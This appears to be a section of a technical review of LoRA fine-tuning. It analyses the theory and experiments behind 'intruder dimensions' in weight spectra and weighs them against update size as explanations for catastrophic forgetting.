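An update creates an intruder dimension only if at least one of its directions is strong enough to stand out from the pretrained matrix. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' example, the new direction's strength exceeds the matrix's largest singular value. Xie and Alanwar, in a preprint from July 2026, calculate the minimum strength needed for each weight matrix. They build on a theorem about what happens to a large matrix when a few strong directions are added to it, from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011).

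### A random matrix with one added direction

A large n × n matrix W of independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1/n, has singular values between 0 and 2. Suppose we add a rank-one update θuvᵀ to W, where the write direction u and the read direction v are random vectors of length 1, and θ is the strength of the update.

As long as θ is at most 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 and its singular vectors have almost no overlap with u and v. Once θ exceeds 1, a new singular value separates from the others. For a very large matrix,

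new singular value = θ + 1/θ

squared cosine between the new write direction and u = 1 − 1/θ²

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

The critical strength is 1, half the largest singular value of W. The update can be weaker than that singular value because W also contributes to the new direction. W already turns v into an output of length about 1, and it already turns some other input direction into an output with a component of about 1 along u. An input that combines v with that other direction uses both effects, which adds 1/θ to the strength of the new direction.

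The critical strength is also small compared with the norm of W, which is √n, or 64 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An update with less than 2 percent of that norm can therefore create a new dominant direction if the update lies entirely in one direction.

Spreading an update over several directions can prevent an intruder dimension. Suppose the update has a norm of 2. If it uses a single direction, it produces a new singular value of 2.5. If it uses 16 equally strong directions, each has a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5, so none of them separates and the largest singular value stays at 2. With equal strengths, an update of this norm can exceed the threshold strength of 1 only if it uses fewer than four directions.

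### The condition for a measured spectrum

The spectra of pretrained matrices differ from those of random ones, but a similar calculation works for them. It starts from an exact equation. Let aᵢ be the cosine between u and the pretrained write direction uᵢ, and bᵢ the cosine between v and the pretrained read direction vᵢ. For a square matrix, every new singular value z of W + θuvᵀ satisfies

[Σ aᵢ² z/(z² − σᵢ²)] × [Σ bᵢ² z/(z² − σᵢ²)] = [1/θ − Σ aᵢbᵢσᵢ/(z² − σᵢ²)]²

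The theory then assumes that the update points in a generic direction, meaning one with no special relation to the pretrained singular vectors. Each aᵢ² and bᵢ² is then about 1/n. The products aᵢbᵢ are positive as often as negative, so the last sum nearly cancels. This leaves

D(z) = 1/θ², with D(z) = [(1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)]²

For a non-square matrix with a shorter side N and a longer side L, the function becomes

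D(z) = [(1/N) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)] × [(1/L) (Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²) + (L − N)/z)]

Above the largest pretrained singular value, D(z) falls as z rises. Its value at the upper edge of the spectrum is therefore the largest it can take there, and this determines the weakest update that still gives a solution:

θ_crit = 1/√D(edge)

In the random matrix, D(2) = 1, which gives the critical strength of 1.

The critical strength depends on the shape of the whole spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also analyze a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. It has the same energy as the random matrix above, but D(z) grows without limit near the edge, so the critical strength is zero. For example, an update with θ = 0.5 produces a separate singular value at about 1.28. In general, a matrix with many singular values crowded near the top has a low critical strength.

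For a LoRA update, Xie and Alanwar take the strongest direction of BA and calculate a critical scale

s* = θ_crit / ((α/r) σ₁(BA))

The factor s* is how much the trained update would have to be multiplied by to reach the critical strength, at which an intruder dimension appears. If s* is 0.5, the update is already twice as strong as it needs to be to create an intruder, and if s* is 2, its strength would have to double.

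The formula has no fitted parameters, but it requires choosing where to evaluate D. Evaluating it at exactly the largest measured singular value makes one term divide by zero, which would make the critical strength zero. The theorem avoids this problem because it applies in the limit of ever larger matrices, where no single singular value near the edge matters. Real matrices have a limited number of singular values, and a few can stand apart from the rest.

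Xie and Alanwar use two evaluation points, the "full edge" at the top of the whole spectrum and the "bulk edge" where its dense part ends. They report a sensitivity ratio, which appears to be the factor by which the choice of point changes the critical strength. The ratio is 2.2 to 2.4 for most of the models and 3.4 to 4.3 for the mixture-of-experts and encoder–decoder models.

Other theories of LoRA concern different questions. For example, *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) predicts the test error of a rank-one adapter in a simplified attention model trained on synthetic data.

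### Five artificial updates of equal norm

To test the role of strength and direction, Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates to about 24 matrices from a Qwen model. Each update's norm was twice the critical strength, so an update along a single generic direction should produce an intruder when scaled to half its full size (s = 0.5). This matches the update of norm 2 in the random matrix.

| Directions in the update | Position relative to the pretrained directions | Result |
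|---|---|---|
| One | Generic | Intruder in every matrix, at a median s of 0.500 |
| Sixteen | Generic | Intruders at about three times that scale |
| One | Aligned with the strongest | No intruder at any scale |
| Several | Aligned with the strongest | No intruder at any scale |
| One | Aligned with the dense part of the spectrum | New dominant singular value at s ≈ 0.50, but no intruder |

The first result matches the formula almost exactly, and spreading the update delayed the intruders as expected. With 16 equal directions, each is weaker by a factor of √16, so the simple calculation predicts that intruders appear at four times the scale, whereas they appeared at three times. The calculation treats the directions as independent, with the same threshold for all, but in practice some cross earlier than others, and one is enough to produce an intruder.

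A strong update does not create an intruder dimension if it is aligned with existing pretrained directions. Strengthening a direction that is already dominant doesn't add a new one. An update can also move a weaker pretrained direction to the top of the spectrum, but the cosine test doesn't count it as an intruder because it still resembles the original direction.

This experiment shows that the formula works on the spectra of real weight matrices, but the generic updates satisfied the formula's main assumption by construction, so the experiment does not show that the formula works for trained adapters.

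### Predictions for trained adapters

The main test covered 18 adapters for seven models. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 are ordinary transformers. The other three are Mamba (a state-space model), OLMoE (a mixture-of-experts model) and FLAN-T5-XL (an encoder–decoder model, which processes the input and generates the output with separate stacks of layers).

For each adapted matrix, which they call a layer, Xie and Alanwar varied the scale s and recorded the value at which an intruder first appeared. They report 9,840 such scans. On 82 percent of the layers, the measured value was between half and double the predicted scale s*.

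This score is less impressive than it looks, because a constant baseline, which ignores the differences between the spectra, scores 83 percent on the same measure, also above the 70 percent target that Xie and Alanwar set in advance. A constant can do this well because a prediction only has to be within a factor of two of the threshold, and the thresholds often vary little. In one OLMoE layer, for instance, the critical strengths of the 64 experts differed by a factor of at most 2.6, so a single value in the middle of that range would be within a factor of about 1.6 of all of them.

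The score rises to 98 percent when Xie and Alanwar take the geometric mean of the full-edge and bulk-edge predictions. They had specified both evaluation points in advance, but apparently not this combination. It still scored 97 to 100 percent on new adapters in a second batch of experiments. The measured thresholds therefore seem to lie mostly between the two predictions, or close to them.

Telling layers apart is a harder test. Xie and Alanwar used the prediction to separate layers that had an intruder at the trained strength from those without one, and report a mean AUC of 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen layer with an intruder ranks as closer to its threshold, or further past it, than a randomly chosen layer without one. Guessing gives 0.5, as would assigning the same critical scale to every layer.

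But s* also includes the strength of the update, and stronger updates should produce more intruders regardless of the pretrained spectrum. Measuring how much the spectrum adds would require comparing the AUC with that of a ranking by update strength alone.

The order of the thresholds within a model is harder to predict in some families. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was only 0.33 to 0.5 for OLMo 2 and some of the Qwen adapters with the full edge, but at least 0.82 in every family of the main study with the bulk edge. The ranking therefore also depends on the evaluation point, and the one Xie and Alanwar had designated as primary was not always better.

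They also tested six published adapters that other people had trained, with ranks from 16 to 64, including one for instructions in Bengali and one for medical questions. The formula came within a factor of two on 81 percent of the layers, about the same as for their own adapters. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on their training recipe, although the constant baseline again limits how much can be concluded from the percentage.

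The study is also less broad than it seems from its 9,840 scans, because 6,272 of them come from two OLMoE adapters, in which every expert has its own matrices. The prediction was within a factor of two for 98 to 99 percent of the layers in these adapters, compared with 72 to 74 percent for FLAN-T5-XL, the lowest. The overall figure is 82 percent, so it probably does not give every scan equal weight.

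Xie and Alanwar describe the study as pre-specified, but they did not register their plans with an outside body. For the second batch, they wrote down the experiments, expected outcomes and targets in a file that accompanies their code. They ran most configurations only once. In the main study, all of their own adapters used α = 2r, and they tested five of the seven models on only one kind of task.

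Xie and Alanwar report a pre-specified test that failed. The test used a classical bound, which guarantees that the strongest singular vectors rotate only a limited amount when an update is weaker than half the gap between neighbouring singular values. They had required at least 30 percent of the layers to meet this condition, but none did. The gaps in real matrices are too small for bounds of this type, like the one used in *The Path Not Taken*, to give any guarantee for these adapters.

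### Why real intruders appear early

In 22 of 24 adapters, including the six from outside, intruders appeared at a lower update strength than the full-edge formula predicted. The median difference was a factor of 1.2 in Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 in Llama and OLMo 2.

Because intruders appear earlier than the formula predicts, it underestimates how common they are. Across Mistral adapters of different ranks, the formula predicted that 26 to 55 percent of the matrices would have an intruder at the trained strength, but the measured shares were 49 to 91 percent.

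Over 3,992 scans, the measured threshold was typically 0.80 times the predicted one. Xie and Alanwar explain most of the difference with two corrections. They first replaced the assumption of a generic direction with the actual values of aᵢ² and bᵢ² for the strongest direction of each update, which raised the ratio to 0.90. They then calculated a threshold for every direction of the update and used whichever was crossed first, which raised the ratio to 0.95. The remaining gap is smaller than the steps between the scales they tested.

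Including the sum over aᵢbᵢ made the predictions worse. The sum was positive in 50.0 percent of cases, as expected by chance.

The paper calls the intruder's early appearance an "anti-alignment bias", but the first correction suggests that the update is slightly aligned with the stronger pretrained directions. In the exact equation, directions with singular values close to z have the largest terms, so an update that favours them needs less strength to separate. Such an update can still create an intruder if it is spread over enough of these directions to have a low cosine similarity with each one.

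Intruders may also appear early partly because a new direction only has to reach the top ten to count as one, while the full edge corresponds to the top of the entire spectrum.

### Learning rate and rank

Since the critical strength depends only on the pretrained matrix, training settings matter through the strength of the update. Xie and Alanwar varied the learning rate for a rank-256 adapter on Mistral-7B and kept the rest of the recipe the same:

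| Learning rate | Matrices past the threshold, % |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0 |
| 0.00005 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 27 |
| 0.0002 | 91 |
| 0.0004 | 93 |
| 0.0008 | 100 |

The steepest rise came between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002. At 0.0001, the median critical scale was 1.49, so a typical update would have had to be about 1.5 times as strong to create an intruder dimension. At 0.0002, the median was 0.65, so a typical update was already about 1.5 times as strong as necessary.

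Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied the learning rate for rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa. After five epochs on MNLI, the models had similar accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had many more intruders. At much lower rates, the models learned too slowly to reach the same accuracy, which limited how far lowering the rate could help avoid intruders.

A higher rank does not by itself prevent intruders. On Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49 percent at rank 8 to 66 percent at rank 64 and 91 percent at rank 256, the opposite of the trend in the main RoBERTa experiments. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for every rank, whereas the RoBERTa recipe lowered it as the rank increased. The strongest direction of the update also grew with rank, from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median critical strength.

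A rank-256 adapter could spread its energy over 256 directions, but training may use them unequally. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compares optimisers on a rank-128 adapter for GPT-2 Small. AdamW, the standard optimiser, put a much larger share of the update's energy into the leading direction than the paper's own method, which is designed to spread it more evenly. This was a single run on a small model, but it shows that the optimiser can affect how concentrated an update is, even at the same rank.

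The scaling factor also matters. At rank 64 on Mistral-7B, replacing α/r with the larger α/√r strengthened the adapter and increased the share of matrices with an intruder dimension from 66 to 96 percent.

### Why full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as their LoRA adapters. Only 0.5 percent of the matrices in Qwen had an intruder, and none in Llama did. They attribute this to the spread of the updates:

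| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the update | about 385 | about 345 |
| Strongest new direction, as a fraction of the critical strength | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The update's energy was spread over several hundred directions, so the strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to separate, and all 420 matrices were below their thresholds. Xie and Alanwar say that LoRA puts comparable energy into at most r directions and can therefore cross the same threshold.

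The account agrees with the experiment on artificial updates, but the reported figures suggest that the full fine-tuning updates were also much smaller than LoRA updates that create intruders. The norm of an update is at most the square root of its participation ratio times the strength of its strongest direction. For Qwen, this upper limit is √385 × 0.005, or about 0.10, times the critical strength. For Llama, it is about 0.15 times. Even if all of the update's energy had gone into one generic direction, it would not have created an intruder. A LoRA update would need at least 100 times as much energy to reach the critical strength in Qwen, and at least 45 times as much in Llama.

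This calculation assumes that the new direction was about as strong as the strongest direction of the whole update. Xie and Alanwar measured only the part of each update outside certain pretrained directions, so the full updates may have been larger than the estimate. If the two methods' updates had comparable energy, the part they didn't measure must have been large.

The ratio between the sizes of LoRA and full fine-tuning updates isn't fixed either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case of RL post-training in which LoRA changed the model's weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did, partly because full fine-tuning also changed the embeddings and the output head, which had no adapters.

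Spreading the energy would probably prevent intruders even if the updates were the same size. If a full update had a norm of twice the critical strength and used 385 equal directions, each direction would have only about a tenth of the strength needed to create an intruder. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the margin of 100 to 200 times seems to reflect both the spread of the updates and their small size.

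Heavier training can bring an update much closer to the threshold. Altaf found that post-training changed the weights of Qwen3-8B by 8.4 percent of their norm, and that the update's stable rank was 8.2 percent of the maximum. In a 4,096 by 4,096 random matrix with a critical strength of 1, an update with these proportions would have a norm of 5.4 and a stable rank of about 336. Its strongest direction would have a strength of 5.4/√336, or about 0.29, which is between a quarter and a third of the threshold. This estimate is rough because pretrained matrices have different spectra from random ones.

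Shuttleworth and colleagues had proposed a different reason for the asymmetry, which is that the two methods follow different update rules. With plain gradient descent, where G is the gradient for a weight matrix and η the learning rate, the first steps are

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

Here A₀ is the random starting value of A. The factor A₀ᵀA₀ keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on r random input directions, so LoRA's first step can use at most r directions. This restriction makes a strong direction more likely, but the direction becomes an intruder only if it is strong enough. The rank-256 adapter on Mistral-7B had the same restriction but produced no intruders at a learning rate of 0.000025.

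## Whether intruder dimensions predict forgetting better than update size

Intruder dimensions and overall update size are competing explanations of forgetting in LoRA. A higher learning rate, a larger α or longer training usually increases both, and weakening an intruder dimension usually reduces both. So neither the correlation Shuttleworth and colleagues found nor their edits to finished models can fully separate the two explanations.

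To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the number of intruder dimensions without changing the size of the update, or the reverse. Xie and Alanwar ran the most direct tests, and their results partly support both explanations. No independent group appears to have repeated these tests.

### Where perplexity starts to rise

Xie and Alanwar first asked whether forgetting and intruders begin to appear at about the same update strength. They multiplied a whole trained adapter by a scale s, with s = 1 as the trained strength, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The "knee" is the smallest scale they tested at which perplexity exceeds 1.5 times the base model's. They compared this knee with the adapter's median threshold, the scale by which half of the adapted matrices have an intruder.

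| Adapter (rank, data) | Median threshold | Perplexity at s = 1 | At s = 2 | At s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (256, mathematics) | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | – |
| Mamba-2.8B (256, mathematics) | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (256, mathematics) | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (16, instructions) | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Across 16 adapters, the Spearman correlation between the knee and the median threshold was 0.86. The knee came at 0.8 to 2.3 times the median threshold, typically 1.4 times. Defining the knee as the point where perplexity reaches 1.2 or 2 times its base value hardly changed the correlation.

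Part of this correlation arises because the threshold and the knee are both measured as scales. If one adapter's update is twice as strong as another's, it needs only half the scale to reach any given strength, so its threshold and knee would both be half as high even if forgetting depended only on the size of the update. The test is therefore whether the threshold predicts the knee better than the update's norm does.

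The search range also makes a high correlation more likely. Xie and Alanwar tested each adapter at eight scales between 0.5 and 3 times its own median threshold, so any knee within that range is fairly close to the threshold. The largest threshold was 7.8 times the smallest. If the thresholds were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and each knee fell at a random point in its search range, the correlation would still be about 0.75. All 16 knees lay inside their ranges, which counts in favour of the threshold, but each range spans a factor of six.

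In a second batch of 59 adapters, the agreement was looser. In 17 of them, the knee came before the median threshold. The results for Mistral-7B show how much the ratio can vary within one base model:

| Rank | Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder at s = 1, % | Knee | Knee ÷ median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 49 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 128 | 0.0002 | 75 | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| 256 | 0.000025 | 0 | 2.73 | 0.65 |
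| 256 | 0.00005 | 3 | 1.82 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.0004 | 93 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The last ratio is at the bottom of the search range, so the true knee may be even lower. An early knee doesn't rule out intruders as the cause, because some matrices cross their thresholds well before the median one. But the median threshold alone clearly doesn't determine when forgetting starts. One possible reason is that the rank-256 adapters trained at low rates spread their energy over more directions, which would make their total updates larger by the time the strongest direction reached its threshold.

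### Scaling only some of the matrices

Xie and Alanwar's second test held the size of the update fixed. They divided an adapter's matrices into those above their predicted thresholds at a given scale and those below. They then applied the update to one group at a time, adjusting its strength so that its total norm was the same for both groups.

In the rank-256 Mistral adapter at s = 2, the group above threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while the group below raised it to 39, which is the 240-fold difference that the paper highlights. In Qwen at s = 4, the groups raised perplexity by 4.20 and 2.69, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio in Llama was about 1.5.

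The Mistral result is much less striking when measured in loss, because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. The two groups increased loss by about 7.6 and 2.1 nats, a ratio of 3.6.

The two Mistral groups were also very unequal in size. The group above threshold had 221 matrices, and the model has only 224 in its layers, so the group below must have had three. Matching the total norm meant giving those three about 74 times as much energy per matrix on average. The test therefore compared a change to almost the entire model with a very strong change to three matrices. Perplexity for the 221 matrices was close to the 9,092 that the whole adapter produced at the same scale. A model may be able to use the residual stream to partly bypass three damaged matrices, but not 221.

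The comparison is fairer for Qwen, which has 143 matrices above threshold and 53 below. Xie and Alanwar regard even these ratios as lower bounds, because matching the norm pushed some matrices in the weaker group past their thresholds. But the groups may have differed in depth and module type, and spreading the same norm over more matrices could by itself do more harm. Repeating the test with random groups of 143 and 53 matrices would show how much the thresholds add. The results do show that the total norm isn't the only thing that matters.

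### Capping the strength of an update

If strong directions cause forgetting, limiting their strength should reduce forgetting. Xie and Alanwar lowered α separately for each matrix so that the strongest direction of its update would end training at 0.7 times the critical strength. Matrices already below that level kept their original α. The rule needs one earlier training run to estimate how strong the updates will become.

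They compared this cap with simply halving the learning rate. The table shows the results for the rank-256 Mistral adapter, with the accuracy ranges covering several versions of the cap:

| Training | Rise in Wikipedia perplexity | Task perplexity | GSM8K, % | HellaSwag, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 4.71 | 1.427 | 64.6 | 53.4 |
| Strength cap | 1.77 | 1.333 | 66.0–68.4 | 57.8–58.5 |
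| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 1.318 | 68.8 | 59.0 |

The base model scored 62.6 percent on HellaSwag. The cap reduced forgetting, measured by perplexity, by 62 percent and recovered about half of the lost accuracy, without harming the mathematics scores. Halving the learning rate reduced forgetting by 76 percent and did at least as well on the task.

When Xie and Alanwar gave every matrix the same α instead of an individual cap, choosing α to match the average strength under the caps, the results were the same within noise. Individual caps had a 16 percent advantage in perplexity but no visible advantage in accuracy. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the benefit of capping came from reducing the overall strength of the update.

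This means that a user can get the same benefit without knowing which matrices are close to their thresholds. It doesn't prove that intruder dimensions are harmless, because a weaker update also has fewer of them.

The Qwen adapter is more informative because few of its matrices had intruders. Halving its learning rate reduced the rise in perplexity by 60 percent, from 0.35 to 0.14, which is about the same relative reduction as the cap achieved on Mistral. Xie and Alanwar don't consider this a real gain, because forgetting was already low and the benchmark scores didn't change. When they instead strengthened Qwen's weaker updates towards their thresholds, perplexity rose by 0.99. Both results suggest that update size matters even below the threshold, although each comes from a single run.

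The thresholds may still be useful for judging how strong an update a model can tolerate. Fine-tuned with the same recipe, Mistral forgot far more than Qwen, as its thresholds predicted. But the critical strength scales with the size of the pretrained weights, so doubling every weight in a matrix would double it. Comparing an update with its critical strength therefore partly measures the update's relative size, and the relative norm ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ might predict Mistral's fragility just as well.

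### Size as measured on the model's own inputs

The norm of an update treats all input directions equally, but a model uses some of them far more than others. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the VeFA method, derive a better measure for a simple case. They consider a single linear layer trained with squared error and assume that its pretrained weights are already the best possible ones for the pretraining data. An update ΔW then raises the expected loss on that data by

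average of ‖ΔW x‖²

taken over the pretraining inputs x. This is the average squared change in the layer's output.

Suppose the inputs have an average squared length of 9 along one direction and 1 along another. An update of strength 1 raises the loss by 9 if it reads the first direction and by 1 if it reads the second, regardless of its write direction.

Wang and colleagues split the increase into a part inside the space of the strongest pretrained write directions and a part outside it, and attribute the outside part to intruders. But under the formula, both parts do the same harm for the same change in output. If new write directions are especially harmful in a real network, it must be because of how later layers process them, and the linear model has no later layers.

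If an update's read directions are random, the formula gives an average squared change in the output of ‖ΔW‖²‖x‖²/n for inputs with n entries, which depends on the update's size but not its rank. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) added random Gaussian matrices of rank 4, 8, 16, 128 and 256 to Qwen3-0.6B and measured its next-token loss. The loss rose sharply beyond a certain norm, and the rank made no difference.

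This is some of the best evidence that update size predicts forgetting better than intruder dimensions do. At equal norm, each direction of a rank-4 update is about eight times as strong as each direction of a rank-256 update. The rank-4 updates should therefore create intruders at much smaller norms, yet they did no more damage. But Koubbi and colleagues did not count intruders, so it is unclear whether their tests included norms at which only the low-rank updates created them.

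Their theory describes a simplified transformer with one attention head that repeats in every layer. Token vectors move from layer to layer and gather around u₁, the strongest direction of the value matrix V. They assume that V and its update are symmetric. Let "gap" be the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of V. The update has three parts: a acts along u₁ itself, b carries u₁ into other directions, and E acts only among those other directions. The tokens still gather around a single direction near u₁ if

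gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

The new direction then differs from u₁ by an amount of order (2‖b‖ + ‖E‖)/(gap + a). With a gap of 2, a = 0, ‖b‖ = 0.1 and ‖E‖ = 0.3, this ratio is 0.25. The shift grows if the update is larger or points in a less favourable direction.

When Koubbi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of different ranks, forgetting depended on rank as well as update size (the norm). They also measured how much of u₁, the strongest read direction in a real value matrix, lay in the space that each adapter reads from, and divided this by the amount expected for a random adapter of the same rank. The ratio stayed above 1, and at ranks 8 and 32 it rose during training. Compared with random adapters, trained ones therefore read more of a direction that the pretrained model uses strongly, which could make them more harmful at the same norm.

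The effect also spread through the network. Koubbi and colleagues found the first layer whose activations had changed by more than 20 percent. Early in training it was around layer 28, the value they also used when no layer had changed that much. By the end it was around layer 16.

### Staying within the pretrained output space

*Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation for forgetting, that it depends on whether an update stays inside a matrix's original output space. LoRA lets the matrix write to directions outside that space. The paper's method, GAIN, multiplies a pretrained matrix by a diagonal matrix of trained scale factors instead of adding BA to it. One version rescales the attention output projection, and another, GAIN-FFN, also rescales the inputs of the MLP's down projection.

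Taken literally, the explanation can't work for most square weight matrices, because they have full rank. Their outputs already span the entire output space, so no update can add a direction outside it. Xie and Alanwar also point out that the explanation can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning.

Yao and colleagues measure the overlap between the ten strongest directions before and after training. The overlap was at least 0.88 for their two methods and at most 0.56 for LoRA and its variant DoRA, and methods with less overlap forgot more. Diagonal scaling, which GAIN uses, generally rotates the singular vectors, although the paper claims it leaves them unchanged. This rotation is why even GAIN's overlap was below 1. The comparison covers only four methods, which differ in ways other than overlap.

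Yao and colleagues trained five models with 774 million to 70 billion weights on eight kinds of text, one after another. Compared with the pretrained model, perplexity on the earlier kinds of text ended 7 to 13 percent lower with GAIN-FFN and 18 to 36 percent higher with LoRA. Lowering LoRA's learning rate or penalising changes to its weights reduced forgetting, but LoRA then learned less.

After training on only one domain, medical abstracts, the advantage nearly disappears once LoRA has a suitable learning rate. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

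| Method | Learning rate | Medical perplexity, % change | WikiText perplexity, % change | ARC-Easy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | 0.003 | −8.3 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| LoRA | 0.001 | −7.4 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| LoRA | 0.01 | −7.7 | +10.4 | −4.7 |

LoRA learned almost the same amount at both rates, but the higher rate caused much more forgetting.

GAIN also keeps its updates small. In the eight-domain experiment with GPT-2 Large, the scale factors for the attention output projection stayed between 0.94 and 1.06, so the norm of the update was at most 6 percent of the matrix's norm. GAIN's success therefore doesn't show whether the directions or the size of the update protected the model from forgetting.

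VeFA is a similar method that rescales a layer's inputs. On seven image-classification datasets with 16 training examples per class, it averaged 89.5 percent accuracy, compared with 88.3 percent for rank-2 LoRA. On datasets not used for training, LoRA lowered accuracy by an average of 4.5 points and VeFA by 0.1. VeFA forgot less without learning less, but it trained a quarter as many parameters, and the comparison did not control for update size.

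Wang and colleagues tested new write directions more directly. They took LoRA models that had become worse at other tasks and removed the part of each update outside the main pretrained output space. This often restored some of the lost accuracy. But it also made the updates smaller, which could explain the recovery, as it could when an intruder is weakened. In the updates they measured in RoBERTa-large, most of the change was already inside the pretrained space.

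### The angle between tasks and the rank of the output head

Forgetting in sequential training may also depend on how the tasks relate to one another. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes the formula

forgetting = c(1 − cos²θ) + d

where θ is the smallest angle between the sets of gradient directions for two tasks, and c and d are fitted constants. In synthetic tasks with chosen angles, 1 − cos²θ had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting.

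In the fitted formula, forgetting increases as the tasks move further apart, but the derivation suggests the reverse. To first order, learning a new task changes the loss on an old one by the dot product of the old task's gradient and the update. When the two are at right angles, this product is zero and the remaining term grows with the squared norm of the update, so in that case the update's size determines how much is forgotten. Steele acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and suggests that more distinct tasks may also be easier to forget.

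The formula did poorly on real images. In a vision model trained on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn, the correlation between pairs of tasks was −0.507. Steele attributes the negative correlation to differences in task difficulty and reports a correlation of 0.525 when analyzing by layer. O-LoRA, which keeps the adapters for successive tasks at right angles, did not reduce forgetting significantly (p = 0.73).

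Steele also concludes that rank matters little when tasks are far apart. On CIFAR-100, forgetting was 8.6 percent at rank 4, 13.5 percent at rank 8 and 12.7 percent at rank 16. But α stayed at 16, so the scaling factor α/r fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

The spectrum of the pretrained output head does not usefully predict forgetting either. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with different batch sizes, weight decay and other settings. They then fine-tuned them on Python code and measured their loss on pretraining text. Models whose output heads had very different entropy effective ranks ended with similar losses. Loss rose slightly more in models with higher ranks, but the rise also depended on how good the model had been before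 fine-tuning. The study measured the spectrum of one pretrained matrix, not of the fine-tuning updates, so it does not test whether intruder dimensions predict forgetting.

### Adapters that avoid the strongest directions

Some variants of LoRA control where the update falls among the pretrained weights' singular directions. MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions, while PiSSA starts from the strongest. *OPLoRA* (2025) keeps the update at right angles to the strongest 16 or 128 directions. It compared this method with four other versions of LoRA and measured forgetting on three common-sense tests. Methods whose updates overlapped less with the strongest pretrained directions caused less forgetting.

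If this finding holds up, intruders alone cannot easily explain it. Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates created no intruders when aligned with the strongest directions, so steering an update away from those directions does not protect against intruders. Such steering could still reduce forgetting by leaving unchanged the directions the pretrained model uses most, as Koubbi and colleagues suggest.

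*Least but not Last* (2026), which proposes adapting the middle of the spectrum, provides evidence that the starting point affects forgetting. It compares ordinary LoRA with OLoRA, a variant that starts from an orthogonal basis of the pretrained weights. On three tasks, their accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, but LoRA's forgetting scores were 5.5, 3.4 and 4.3, while OLoRA's were 8.4, 7.3 and 11.9. Similar accuracy can therefore come with very different amounts of forgetting, although the different starting points could also have led to updates of different sizes.

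A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each method. *Learning Rate Matters* tested Gemma-3-1B on mathematics at rank 128. LoRA, MiLoRA and PiSSA reached similar best scores of 20.5, 20.0 and 20.7, but at the lowest learning rate they scored 6.9, 8.8 and 11.1. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* also found that variants with special starting points did better than LoRA at low rates. Methods compared at the same rate may therefore be at different stages of learning, which may account for differences in forgetting. Neither paper's comparison measured forgetting, so it remains open whether MiLoRA or OPLoRA forgets less than a well-tuned LoRA.

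### An experiment that could decide between them

The most direct experiment would combine Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates with the loss measurements of Koubbi and colleagues. Xie and Alanwar gave their updates equal norm, but used them only to see when intruder dimensions appeared. Adding such updates to every matrix of a model and measuring its loss on pretraining text would show whether the intruders do harm.

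An experiment could compare two updates with the same norm, one concentrated in a single direction above the critical strength and the other spread over 16 directions that all stay below it. If size determines forgetting, both updates should raise the loss by about the same amount. If intruders cause additional harm, the first should raise it more, but only once its direction exceeds the critical strength. The two updates should also produce the same average ‖ΔWx‖² on pretraining text, because an update that acts more strongly on common inputs would do more damage for that reason alone.

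Artificial updates teach the model nothing, so trained adapters need a test too:

1. Train adapters on several base models with different learning rates, ranks and values of α, and keep checkpoints that reach the same target score.
2. Compare checkpoints whose updates have the same norm but different numbers of intruders, and others with the same number of intruders but different norms.
3. In each finished model, weaken the intruders. In a separate copy, remove the same amount of energy from other directions of the update in the same matrices.
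4. Measure both the target score and the change in loss, in nats, over several training seeds.

The third step needs randomly chosen directions as well as deliberately chosen ones, because a deliberate choice can lead to more forgetting than a random one. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) used gradients to choose which entries of the B matrices to train in a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-3B. Training a random selection of the same number of entries led to less forgetting.
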